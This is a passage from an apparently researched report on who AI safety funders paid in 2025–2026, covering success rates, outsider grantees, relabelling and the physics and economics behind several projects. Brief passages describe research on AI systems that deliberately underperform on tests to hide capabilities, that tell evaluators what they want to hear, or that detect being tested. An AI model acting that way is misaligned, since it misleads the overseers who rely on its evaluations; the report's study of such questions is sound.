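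Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, does not appear to have published that number, how many applicants it invited to send full proposals, how many it funded through the call, or how much it awarded in total. The call page shows that it answered some EOIs with "revise and resubmit" and, after the April deadline, kept the form open for those applicants until 15 July. The Alignment Project did not offer a second chance at the first stage. A newcomer who had framed a good idea badly may have benefited more from the chance to resubmit than from a sponsor later on.

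Since then, staff have mostly discussed demand in job adverts, where a funder has reason to stress how much good work it lacks the people to fund. In *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), Coefficient Giving reported "substantial interest" from researchers throughout the year, without saying how much. It had only three grantmakers on the team and said that it had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals for lack of time. With more staff, it might reopen the call, perhaps permanently.

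The technical team's spending suggests the same thing. The team made $40 million in grants in 2024 (by coincidence, the sum planned for the call) and expected to pass $130 million in 2025. Mendel soon raised the 2025 figure to $140 million, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* gives $150 million or more. He also reports that the team thinks the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same as spending roughly tripled. If that is right, a good deal of fundable work had been going without money. But the team was judging its own decisions, and the totals include general support for established organisations such as Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, so they can't be treated as a result of the call. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, counts 226 grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, but these cover all its AI safety giving.

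Luke Muehlhauser, also of Coefficient Giving, writing as lukeprog (2025), said in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders don't receive promising applications for most of the activities they would like to see. His examples include policy work in neglected countries and projects to improve model specifications (the documents that set out how a model should behave). This is compatible with the adverts, because he was describing a shortage of people to start projects in particular areas, while the technical team had more research proposals than it could investigate. In another recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of staff says the field is held back by a shortage of people who can find and vet projects, and create new ones by recruiting founders. In 2026, Coefficient Giving still expected to turn down many proposals, "even good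 ones".

For applicants from outside machine learning, the shortage of grantmakers matters more than the shortage of money. Mendel admits that when the team neglects an area, it is often because nobody has the time to think about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. A colleague commenting on his post thought that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Another commenter, a critic of the funder, agreed that most of its grantmakers lacked the technical understanding to judge work on the hardest parts of alignment. If one hire can change theorists' chances, a psychologist's chances in the same call may have depended on whether any of three people knew some psychology.

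The same colleague credited Mendel with dozens of grants to capable people, and thought many of them would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. This is the most direct statement from the funder's staff that its money reached newcomers to the field. The colleague did not say how many newcomers there were, and they may have come from machine learning.

### Schmidt Sciences' 2026 round

Schmidt Sciences opened its trustworthy AI call on 18 February 2026 and planned to tell applicants the outcome that summer, according to Granted AI's *Science of Trustworthy AI RFP*. No count of applications or awards seems to be public. The news list on the Schmidt Sciences home page, which runs to 28 October 2026, includes 28 new fellows in another AI programme and $10 million for research on AI and the humanities, but no awards from this call. The list is a selection, so the funder may have told the winners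 privately or announced them elsewhere. Decisions may also be late, as they were at the Alignment Project.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that Schmidt Sciences did not publish a total for the 2026 call, and estimates the organization's AI safety giving that year at $20 million. For 2025, it reports 27 grants totaling $10 million, an average of about $370,000, but not the number of applicants, so there is no success rate for that year either.

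Awards from the 2025 and 2026 rounds are easy to confuse. On 2 April 2026, while the 2026 call was still open, Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) announced a $300,000 grant from the 2025 round.

### What the totals leave out

UK AISI's totals don't show which disciplines the applicants came from, how many were new to AI safety, or whether newcomers did worse than others. A list of winners can't fill these gaps, because very different applicant pools could produce the same list. In the invented example below, 15 of the 60 winners are newcomers in both cases.

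| | Newcomers who applied | Newcomers funded | Established researchers who applied | Established researchers funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 200 | 15 (7.5%) | 600 | 45 (7.5%) |
| Case B | 500 | 15 (3%) | 300 | 45 (15%) |

Newcomers did as well as everyone else in case A, while established researchers were five times as likely as newcomers to win in case B. Knowing only that there were 60 winners out of a total of 800 isn't enough to tell which case is true.

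To settle this, a funder would need to publish how many applications it received, shortlisted and funded for each kind of lead applicant. An applicant's post and publications can point to different fields, so the results should be split into four groups: applicants in machine learning by both post and publications, by post only, by publications only, and by neither. The funder should also separate applicants who had already published on AI safety from those who had not, because machine learning researchers can be new to safety too. UK AISI already has most of the information it would need from the EOI forms. At five minutes each, sorting 800 applicants would take about 67 hours.

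Counting applicants by the research area they chose on the form would take less work, because no one would have to sort them. But a computer scientist could choose economic theory, so the count for that area would not be a count of economists.

The numbers for single disciplines would be small. If 40 economists applied and did as well as everyone else, the expected number of grants would be three, but one or five would not be surprising. Grouping disciplines broadly would give steadier results and make it harder to identify unsuccessful applicants. If newcomers won less often, the table wouldn't explain why. Reviewers might distrust unfamiliar work, or the newcomers' proposals might be weaker, and telling these apart would require at least the reviewers' scores on each criterion.

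Even a full table of applicants would leave out people who never applied. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, a notice for its science faculty, lists the Schmidt Sciences call under "AI, Machine Learning". A statistician there who looked for grants only under statistics could easily have missed it.

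## Who received the money

UK AISI named the 60 winners of the Alignment Project's first round but did not sort them by discipline. It said only that their projects span "mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and more". Learning theory is the mathematical branch of machine learning, so not all of these fields are outside it.

UK AISI, universities and research institutes have described at least 11 of the projects in enough detail to show who leads them. UK AISI gave three examples: one led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, one led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, and one from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, a notice from the department of management science and engineering, describes two more Stanford projects. The Toulouse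 School of Economics reported one in TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). Brooks (2026) described the four Canadian awards in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, and the ELLIS Institute (2026), a machine learning institute in Tübingen, Germany, announced its own.

| Lead researchers | Department or institute | Project | Outsider by post? | Outsider by publications? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
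| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris | Economics, Yale and MIT | Mechanism and information design for alignment and control | Yes | Yes |
| Alex Smolin, Piotr Dworczak | Economics, Toulouse and Northwestern | Designing Human-AI Interactions: Misalignment, Robustness, and Trust | Yes | Yes |
| Yonatan Kahn | Physics, Toronto | Scaling laws, data distributions, and learning dynamics | Yes | Yes |
| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | Physics and applied physics, Stanford | Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking for improving AI predictability | Yes | Silverstein yes, Ganguli no |
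| John Duchi, with Ramesh Johari and Ben Van Roy | Statistics and electrical engineering, Stanford | (Mis)aligned Preferences | Yes | No |
| Ben Van Roy | Management science and engineering, Stanford | A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Yes | No |
| Linglong Kong | Statistics, Alberta; also Amii, an AI institute | Sample-efficient online fine-tuning against resistant behaviors | Mixed | Mixed |
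| Bei Jiang | Statistics, Alberta; also Amii | A unified statistical framework for quantifying rare event risks for language models | Mixed | Mixed |
| Zhijing Jin | Vector Institute, an AI institute in Toronto | Game-theoretic safety guarantees for advanced AI systems | No | No |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | ELLIS Institute, Tübingen | Research on whether models can tell that they are being tested | No | No |
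| LawZero | Non-profit AI laboratory | Scientist AI | No | No |

The announcements give no departments for Silverstein, Ganguli, Kahn, Kong or Jiang, so the table uses the departments where they are known to work. The last column is a judgement based on what each person is best known for, and a count of their papers might change some entries.

### Outsiders by department only

Six of the 11 projects have leads who are clearly outsiders judging by their posts, but only three do judging by publications. The numbers differ because machine learning researchers already read the work of Duchi, Van Roy and Ganguli. Duchi works in departments of statistics and electrical engineering, but he is one of the inventors of AdaGrad, a 2011 method for adjusting how fast each part of a model learns. Van Roy has spent much of his career on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Ganguli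 has published on the theory of neural networks for more than a decade.

Kong and Jiang are harder to classify because each holds two posts. Both are statisticians at the University of Alberta, and both hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which CIFAR says exist to bring leading AI researchers to Canada and keep them there. CIFAR had therefore already chosen both as AI researchers before the Alignment Project did. But neither is necessarily experienced in AI safety. An earlier CIFAR grant to Kong and a collaborator concerned whether synthetic health records could disclose private information, which is a different problem from correcting a misbehaving language model.

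Silverstein is a theoretical physicist, best known for string theory, and judged by most of her publications she is an outsider. But UK AISI credits her and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, with developing the training method that her project will test, so she had begun working on machine learning before she won the grant. Kahn's entry is also uncertain. Amii (2026) describes both of the Toronto winners as Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, while Brooks, writing for the organisation that runs the chairs, gives the title only to Jin. Brooks is more likely to be right.

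Project titles do not reliably show the researchers' disciplines. Jin's project relies on game theory, which economists and mathematicians developed, but she works at an AI institute. CIFAR says that its four projects draw on "game theory, statistics and physics", which is accurate for the methods but only partly describes the researchers' backgrounds.

### How far the 11 can stand for the 60

These 11 projects are not a fair sample of the 60. They come from four of the eight countries with funded projects, and none has a lead at a British university, although the British government runs the fund. Stanford accounts for three of them and CIFAR for four.

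The sample probably also overrepresents researchers from outside machine learning. A school of economics is likely to announce a grant for AI research, while a machine learning laboratory may win several a year and announce few of them. UK AISI chose its three examples to show the variety of its portfolio, so it had a reason to include economists and physicists. Machine learning groups do sometimes publicise these grants, as the ELLIS Institute's notice shows, but that is only one example.

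The sample shows that at least six of the 60 projects (10%) went to researchers from outside machine learning, judging by their jobs, and at least three (5%), judging by their publications. The true shares could be several times higher, because the sample leaves out 49 projects. Looking up each lead on UK AISI's full list would give the exact shares, but nobody seems to have published such a count. None of the named leads in the sample is a cognitive scientist, so UK AISI's claim to have funded cognitive science must rest on other awards.

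Almost everyone in the table with an academic post is already a professor or leads a research group. Bergemann and Morris both hold named chairs, and the most junior economist is an assistant professor. These researchers know how to win a grant and have a university to administer it, which fits the Alignment Project's rule on employment contracts. The sample includes no one who is between careers and has only just come across the subject, although the opening page of a call seems to address such people.

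Project counts also leave out how much money each project received. Each Canadian project gets $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. The ELLIS Institute's grant will pay for five researchers to work full time for two years. If outsiders tend to get the smaller grants, their share of the money is below their share of the projects. That would not be surprising, since a theorist needs less equipment than a laboratory and may ask for less. But UK AISI's announcement did not give the size of Bergemann and Morris's award or most of the others, so nobody outside the fund can check whether outsiders got less.

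### Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences

Even less information is available about the other two large calls. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has a public database of grants, but it does not appear to have published a list of the winners of its 2025 call or sorted them by field. Counting the winners by field would require matching individual grants to the call and then looking up the people. Grants to organisations would be harder to classify, because a research institute has no publication record like an economist's.

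It may be hard to tell whether a recipient comes from outside machine learning. UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Edge* reports that a researcher named Knox received a Coefficient Giving grant for foundational research, though possibly not through the 2025 call. Knox works on reinforcement learning and won a paper award at a conference on it last year. He could be mistaken for a psychologist because his team has proposed psychological models of how people form preferences and tested whether people can be guided towards one model or another. Duchi also looks like an outsider, because of his department.

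Schmidt Sciences has apparently not yet publicly named any winners of its 2026 call. The call's page links to the programme's earlier awards, but there seems to be no published breakdown of them by discipline.

Counting only lead investigators would also miss some of the outsiders Schmidt Sciences funded. Because the funder prefers collaborations, a measurement expert might well join a project that a machine learning professor leads. To a lesser degree, this happens in Duchi's project, where Johari, who is best known for research on online marketplaces, is probably more of an outsider than Duchi.

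Adding together the lists from the Alignment Project, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences would also count some researchers twice, perhaps most often the established ones, since several funders know them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a machine learning paper, acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Schmidt Sciences makes its own awards and also funds the Alignment Project.

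### The AI Safety Fund

A smaller programme, the AI Safety Fund, sought other kinds of expertise by issuing a separate call for each danger. It began in late 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and from philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Meridian Institute ran the fund until 2025, when the institute announced that it would wind down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the same four companies founded, now manages the fund.

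According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the AI Safety Fund issued calls in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and other media). The fund chose 11 of over 100 proposals and has given them more than $5 million, or roughly $450,000 each.

Judging by their titles, four of the 11 projects concern biology, three concern cybersecurity, and four concern AI systems more generally. The biology projects include SecureBio's tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and a system the California Institute of Technology is building to detect dangerous proteins disguised as other ones. In cybersecurity, Morgan State University is comparing how well people perform security work with and without AI tools. The company Nemesys Insights has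 a similar "human uplift" study, which measures how much an AI system improves someone's performance at a task. Running these two studies requires knowing how to design experiments on people, as well as some knowledge of computer security.

The two tests for an outsider do not work here because the Forum named organisations rather than lead researchers. Only four of the 11 recipients are universities. Apollo Research and FAR.AI are established AI safety organisations, so they are insiders, while SecureBio works on biosecurity.

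Still, the calls attracted a different kind of specialist than the Alignment Project did. Machine learning researchers can ignore an economist's theory if they find it unconvincing, but they have much less choice about relying on biologists. If a chatbot explains how to make a pathogen more transmissible, a machine learning researcher may not be able to tell whether the explanation is correct, and therefore how dangerous it is. Biologists can also help without first learning a new subject, so calls of this kind avoid much of the difficulty that newcomers face in alignment research itself.

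The projects are also narrower. Testing what a model knows about viruses does not show how to make the model pursue what its users intend, and the Forum plans to spend the rest of the fund on "narrowly-scoped" projects. The companies that helped pay for the fund also develop the models tested in such projects. They therefore have an interest in which questions it funds researchers to study, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

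### Relabelling

Many of the winners' projects are close to the work they were already known for, so readers may suspect them of relabelling existing research as AI safety. Bergemann and Morris are applying mechanism design, Jiang is applying statistics, and Kahn is using simulated data from particle physics.

A list can show that a new project resembles old work, but not what the researcher would have done without the grant, which is what the charge is about. The charge would be stronger if the winner had already published on the same question, if the results would interest the same readers with the safety passages removed, or if another funder was already paying for the work. It would be weaker if the question made little sense outside AI, or if the researcher had found new collaborators or changed their usual assumptions.

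*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) acknowledges a grant from the Alignment Project. The researchers describe their framework as in the spirit of Bergemann and Morris's earlier work, including a 2005 paper on mechanisms that hold up when the designer knows little about people's beliefs. One example uses ideas from a 2025 paper that Koh wrote with another colleague. The new paper is dated 2 September 2026, little more than six months after the government announced the awards, and its main text runs to over 60 pages. The researchers probably either started before the money arrived or worked quickly because they already had the tools.

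But AI changed their problem. An employer has to pay for a larger bonus, whereas a developer can increase a model's reward in training without spending anything. Bergemann and colleagues use this, together with what each AI knows about the others, to get results that would be too expensive with human workers. They also study AI systems that deliberately do badly on tests to hide what they can do. Economists had also modelled people who withhold evidence long before, but here the agent goes on to act after the test, so the rules have to cover both stages. Koh has posts at both Columbia and Google DeepMind, so the team included someone from an AI developer. The charge of relabelling mostly fails in this case because the question does not continue the team's past work, even though the methods do.

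The objection applies more strongly to Silverstein and Ganguli's project. Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, is an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Silverstein had developed it before the award. Part of the plan is to test whether changing the model's design makes training faster and improves performance, which people who train models would want even if they had no interest in safety. The other part asks whether training with this optimiser can be steered towards solutions aligned with what people want, which is a safety question. Whether the project counts as relabelled depends on which part gets most of the time. The final report that the Alignment Project requires of its grantees should show this, if UK AISI publishes it.

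The full title of Kahn's project mentions scaling laws and high-energy physics but neither safety nor alignment, which suggests he wasn't relabelling old work to fit the call. The project's link to safety may be indirect, which could make the project less valuable but wouldn't show that he was dishonest.

The best reply to the charge is that a funder should want some continuity with a researcher's earlier work. UK AISI says it deliberately chose areas that it thinks the AI safety community neglects. If it then funded an economist to run the experiments that machine learning researchers already run, it would be paying a professor's salary to someone inexperienced in that work. An economist is worth funding for what she already knows, so her project should draw on it. CIFAR wanted Jiang's methods for the same reason. Brooks says Jiang will use standard tools for estimating rare events, which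 people who evaluate language models seldom use.

But the same reply could be used to defend any relabelled project, since those also continue past work. It is convincing only where the question is new. Jiang's question seems new, since she will estimate how often a language model fails in ways that ordinary testing would miss. The AI Safety Fund's protein detector is more doubtful. Its title describes a biosecurity tool that uses AI, which a laboratory might have wanted to build even without concerns about language models. The Forum may still have been right to fund it, because a better detector would help whatever the source of the threat.

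Some funders try to deal with relabelling in their rules. UK AISI has a separate scheme, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and awards up to £200,000 per project. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, the fund asks applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". But only the applicant knows whether this is true, and she has an incentive to say that it is.

Taken literally, the rule would also favour experiments over theory. A laboratory that needs thousands of hours of computing can easily show that it could not proceed without a grant, but a theorist with a named chair could write her paper on her existing salary. The grant would give her time away from teaching, a postdoctoral researcher or two, and perhaps a reason to choose this problem over others. That last effect may be the most important one a call has on established academics, but it is hard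 to detect from an application form.

Machine learning researchers can relabel their work too, and probably more easily than outsiders can. Someone who studies how to make models follow instructions more reliably can call the same experiment product development or alignment, depending on who is paying. Reviewers tend to suspect economists and physicists of this because it is easier to see where their old work ends and the new work begins. The question applies equally to the paper on midtraining, which had grants from two safety funders. Shared funding is common, and each grant may have paid for a different part of the work, but it is difficult to say what effect either one had.

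The 41 shortlisted applicants who did not win Alignment Project grants could provide better evidence of the grants' effect than any award list. If most of them pursued much the same projects with other funding or none, the grants probably changed less than UK AISI would hope. If most returned to their old subjects, the charge of relabelling existing work as safety research would look weak for the winners as well. UK AISI knows who these applicants are and could look up what they have published since.

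## What funded economists, statisticians and physicists are working on

UK AISI announced the Alignment Project awards in February 2026, and few grantees have had time to publish since. Evidence on the outsiders' work comes mostly from short project descriptions, papers published before the grants, and one economics paper from September. Silverstein and Ganguli's physics project is the best documented, because Silverstein has been publishing on its method since 2022.

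### How ordinary training settles on a solution

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training lowers the loss, a measure of the network's error on its training data. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which every point is a possible setting of all the parameters. The usual way to reach low ground is gradient descent. At each step, the computer works out which way the ground slopes and moves the parameters a little way downhill:

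new parameters = old parameters − step size × slope

Most engineers add momentum, which makes the motion resemble a ball rolling downhill with friction. The ball loses energy until it stops in a valley, which may not be the deepest one. Which valley it reaches depends on the starting point, the step size and the random order of the training data, and engineers usually can't calculate in advance how likely each valley is.

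The inductive biases that funders asked theorists to study matter because two models with equally low loss may behave differently in new situations.

### A ball that gets heavier as it descends

Energy Conserving Descent (ECD) removes the friction. De Luca and Silverstein (2022), in *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI*, adapted the idea from a 2004 theory of the early universe that Silverstein had helped to develop. Without friction, an ordinary ball would never settle, because it moves fastest at the bottom of a valley and shoots up the other side. ECD makes the ball slow down on low ground instead. In the version that De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein (2023), in *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning*, developed, the rule is

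speed² = E × (F − F₀)^η

Here F is the loss at the current point, F₀ is a guess at the lowest possible loss, E is a fixed amount of energy, and η is a number of at least 1 that the engineer chooses. When η is 2, halving the gap between the loss and the guess halves the speed. The ball's mass grows as the loss falls, so it can slow down without losing energy. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam compare the ball to a rolling snowball in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026).

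The ball can't come to rest in a high valley, because its speed reaches zero only where the loss equals F₀. De Luca and Silverstein tested ECD on a standard two-parameter landscape with many false valleys. ECD reached the lowest valley from 90 of 100 random starting points, while gradient descent with momentum got close to it from two.

ECD's own weak point is the guess F₀. If the guess is too high, the ball stops wherever the loss equals it, short of the true minimum. If the guess is too low, the ball slows near the bottom but never stops. In *Classical and Quantum Speedups for Non-Convex Optimization via Energy Conserving Descent*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a low guess with a single parameter and two valleys separated by a hill. With ordinary noisy gradient descent, the expected time to cross grows exponentially with the height of the hill. With ECD, for valleys a fixed distance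 apart, it grows only with the logarithm of the height once the hill is tall. The result covers only one parameter in idealised continuous time, and Sun and colleagues don't claim the same reduction in computing steps.

### Why the odds are calculable

Physicists often can't follow a chaotic system in detail, but they can still work out how much time it spends in each state. Once milk has mixed thoroughly into coffee, the chance of finding a given drop in some part of the cup is proportional to the volume of that part. The same reasoning applies to ECD, except that the volume covers momenta as well as positions.

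Conservation of energy fixes the volume that belongs to each position. Write V for (F − F₀)^η. The energy E equals V times the square of the momentum, so at any position the momentum has length √(E/V) but can point in any direction. In a network with n parameters, the possible momenta therefore form the surface of an n-dimensional sphere with that radius. Where the loss is low, V is small and the sphere is large, so more momenta are possible. The area of the sphere is proportional to (E/V)^((n−1)/2). Dividing it by the rate at which energy changes with momentum, which is proportional to √(EV), gives the volume. E is the same everywhere and drops out, leaving the probability of finding the network at parameters Θ:

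p(Θ) is proportional to (F(Θ) − F₀)^(−ηn/2)

With two parameters and η at 1, a point is twice as likely as another whose loss is twice as far above F₀. With 100 parameters, it is about a quadrillion times as likely. The network still need not end up at the very bottom, because a valley in many dimensions has far more room on its slopes than on its floor, which raises the chance of ending up higher.

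The exponent η determines which effect is stronger. In an idealised round valley with a million parameters, if η is 1, the formula puts the network mostly at points whose loss is a million times as far above F₀ as the valley floor is. If η is 2, the typical point is only about twice as far above F₀ as the floor. The 2022 version in effect fixed η at 1, and De Luca and colleagues introduced larger values to concentrate the outcomes near the bottom.

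All this assumes that the ball mixes thoroughly in a reasonable time. De Luca and Silverstein give the example of a box with a tiny hole leading to a much larger room. A ball could bounce around the box for a very long time before it finds the hole. They think this is less of a problem in real loss landscapes, because the slopes push the ball towards low ground, but their view rests on intuition supported by experiments, and they give no general guarantee.

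### What the physicists have tested

De Luca and Silverstein tested their formula directly in a landscape with two equally deep valleys, one wider than the other. It predicted odds of 1.93 to 1 for the wider valley, or about 66%. Over 1,000 runs from the same starting point, the observed ratio was within about 11% of the predicted ratio. The ball mixed well enough only after they added random bounces, which change its direction but not its speed. This is good evidence for the formula in a landscape with two parameters.

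Later experiments used much larger networks but had a different purpose, mostly testing whether ECD trains a network as well as other methods do. The strongest of these methods, such as AdamW and SOAP, keep extra running statistics for each parameter, so they store about three numbers per parameter during training, compared with two for ECD.

| Test | Scale | ECD | Best rival | Did it check the odds? |
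|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two valleys, 2022 | 2 parameters, 1,000 runs | Within about 11% of the calculated ratio | None | Yes |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100), 2023 | 4 runs per method | 82.57% correct | 82.50%, gradient descent with momentum | Only indirectly: the training loss fell as η rose, as the theory implies |
| Classifying proteins in a network, 2023 | 5 runs | Score of 74.67 | 77.44, AdamW | No |
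| Fine-tuning the language model BERT, 2023 | 8 tasks, 3 runs each | Average score of 83.26 | 83.54, AdamW | No |
| Training GPT-2 with standard attention, 2026 | 124 million parameters, best of 2 runs | Loss of 3.93 | 3.38, AdamW | No |
| Training GPT-2 with modified attention, 2026 | 124 million parameters, best of 2 runs | Loss of 3.35 | 3.33, SOAP | No |

The two GPT-2 results show what a physicist can add. ECD trained transformers, the networks behind today's language models, badly, and Silverstein and colleagues used classical mechanics to explain why. In a transformer's attention heads, the components that decide which earlier words matter, one can rotate two of the internal matrices together without changing the output. By a theorem that Emmy Noether published in 1918, every continuous symmetry of this kind comes with a conserved quantity, here a form of angular momentum. The ball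 has a fixed amount of energy, so energy that goes into spinning can't move it downhill. The conserved quantities also suppress the chaos that the probability formula needs. The parameters involved are only about 0.5% of the model.

Silverstein and colleagues therefore added small random vectors inside each attention head, drawn afresh for each batch of data, so that rotating the matrices does change the output. ECD then nearly matched the best competing method. The vectors helped much less in a follow-up test with a more common activation function, the simple operation that each artificial neuron applies to its input. Changing that function alone cut ECD's average loss by 0.71, compared with 0.49 for the random vectors, and adding the vectors after the change cut it by only another 0.03. On a set of logic puzzles, the average gain was about five percentage points, which the researchers say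 was not statistically significant. They also acknowledge that they had few runs, a small model and little data.

Their paper came out at the start of February 2026, before the awards, and credits the Simons Foundation's programmes, so it is not a product of the grant. Developers now train models thousands of times larger than the one in the paper. UK AISI says the project will test ECD "at meaningful scale".

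### Whether predictable training would be safer training

UK AISI hopes that calculating the odds will give researchers some control over them, for example by letting them steer training "toward more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones". The worry is that a simple rule, such as telling evaluators what they want to hear, may fit the training data as well as honesty does.

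As it stands, ECD may favour misaligned models. Between valleys of equal depth, the odds of ending in each one depend on its width, and De Luca and Silverstein note that their method tends to settle in flat, low valleys. Machine learning researchers often associate wide valleys with simple solutions. If that holds here, ECD would favour the simple, misaligned model unless someone changed the landscape. De Luca and Silverstein suggest working backwards from the desired odds to the dynamics that would produce them. But to favour aligned solutions this way, an engineer would need a measure of alignment that a computer could evaluate at every step, and finding such a measure is a large part of the alignment problem.

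Small differences in width also matter a lot in large networks. If one valley is 1% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is about 21,000 times larger (1.01 to the power of 1,000). With millions of parameters, one outcome could be almost certain. Researchers could then predict it very well if they measured the widths accurately, but a consistent error of 1% could reverse the forecast.

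A small experiment could test whether the idea is worth pursuing. Researchers could use ECD to train a small transformer several hundred times on a task that two rules fit equally well, one intended and one not. They could then count how often the model learned each rule and compare the counts with the formula. A close match would give safety researchers a much better reason to take an interest than another comparison with AdamW.

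### Which data would reveal what people want

According to Stanford MS&E, Duchi will work with Johari and Van Roy to study what training data an AI system needs to reflect honest human preferences.

Developers train chatbots partly on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. They use many such choices to estimate a score for each answer, then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. In the usual model, the odds that people prefer answer A to answer B are e^(A's score − B's score), so if A scores 0.69 higher, people should choose it over B by about two to one.

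The following example is invented, and Duchi's team may or may not study cases like it. Three groups of equal size rank three answers.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three groups of equal size compare answers A, B and C. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each answer beats one of the others by two to one. To reproduce these majorities, A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. If the developer collects each comparison equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for each pair, though the true split is 67 to 33. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because the error comes from assuming that one score per answer is enough.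 The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and economists who study voting know them well.

Collecting the comparisons unevenly is worse. Suppose the developer asks people to compare A with B and B with C, but never C with A. The scores now fit the data perfectly. A is 0.69 above B, and B is 0.69 above C, so A is 1.39 above C and the model predicts that people prefer A to C by four to one. In fact they prefer C to A by two to one. The developer could not detect this error from the data and would train the system to give answer A with some confidence.

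The choice of pairs can also give people a reason to lie. With those two comparisons, A wins, which is the worst result for group 2. If its members claim to prefer C to B, then A and C both beat B by two to one and end up with equal scores, which gives group 2 an even chance of getting C, its second choice. The word "honest" in Stanford's description may refer partly to this problem, though the notice doesn't explain it.

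A statistician who designs surveys would look for better data before a better model. If the developer recorded which group each person belonged to, she could fit separate scores for each group, and the contradiction would disappear. She could also ask each person to rank all three answers. One comparison per person would not be enough. If nobody had a fixed ranking and everyone chose A over B, B over C and C over A two times out of three, the totals would be the same as those from three groups, each with its own fixed ranking.

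Better data would not tell the developer what to do next. A chatbot could give each group its favourite answer if it could tell the groups apart, but some rules have to be the same for everyone, such as whether to help with a dangerous request. Three-way cycles are probably rare, but ordinary disagreement between groups is more common, and a single score hides that too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and disputes the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. If that criticism is right, even a perfect record of people's choices would leave out something that a safe system needs.

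Van Roy's own project is more like the physicists' projects. He plans to develop a general mathematical model of how a training process can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. Stanford MS&E describes each of the two projects in one sentence, which is too little to judge the methods by.

### The economists' paper

Bergemann and colleagues study how to set rewards and permissions for AI systems without knowing the systems' goals or everything they can do. They use mechanism design, the branch of economics that includes Carroll's result on paying workers.

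The paper is theoretical and has no experiments. It is presented as preliminary, with deliberately simplified examples, in the hope that it will lead to "more serious empirical work".

Bergemann and colleagues argue that even if it is unclear whether an AI has stable objectives, an economist can describe it as if it were maximising something, as long as its choices are coherent. They expect commercial pressure to make future systems more coherent. They compare themselves to an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without understanding how a bidder's brain works.

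The comparison is fair up to a point, but auctioneers have long experience of how bidders respond to prices, and nobody has comparable experience of how AI systems respond to the rewards in this theory. An experimenter could begin by offering a model the same choice in many wordings and counting how often its answer changed. If it changed often, the theory would be a poor guide to that model, though it might describe later ones well.

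TSE gives little more than a title for the other economics project, Smolin and Dworczak's.

### Whether safety researchers have taken up the work

Safety researchers show little public sign of using these outsiders' work, though they have had little time to do so.

ECD has had the most time to find users, and so far they are mainly in physics and statistics. De Luca, Silverstein and two colleagues applied it to particle physics, and other researchers have used related methods in cosmology and to estimate the uncertainty of neural networks. Sun and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, who thank Silverstein for discussions, studied ECD as an optimisation problem and do not list safety among their aims. Silverstein and colleagues acknowledge that these methods "have not taken hold" for large transformers. Safety researchers would have little reason to adopt ECD until someone shows that the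 probabilities it predicts hold in a language model.

The project also grew out of contacts from long before the call. In 2022, De Luca and Silverstein said that work by Dan Roberts, Josh Batson and Yoni Kahn linking cosmology to optimisation had stimulated their own. Kahn is apparently the Toronto physicist who now has his own Alignment Project grant. The call seems to have given physicists who already worked on machine learning a reason to think about safety, which is a smaller change than bringing in people new to both fields.

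Bergemann and colleagues, who wrote the economics paper, seem to have had contact with safety researchers. They cite much recent safety research and thank Jacob Pfau for conversations. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists Pfau as a co-author of a UK AISI paper on how a developer might use debate between AI systems to argue that a system is safe. The acknowledgement shows only that they talked, and the contact may have come with the funding, since UK AISI offers grantees an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with throughout a project. The economics paper is also too recent for citations to be a useful measure of its influence. A better sign would be a safety team testing one of its results on a real model.

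Apart from the economists' paper, the machine learning paper *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* seems to be the only one from 2026 that clearly credits the Alignment Project in its acknowledgements. There are probably more, since researchers do not always name their funders, and others may not be out yet because a grant's first paper often takes more than a year. Stanford's statisticians and engineers may well have published related work.

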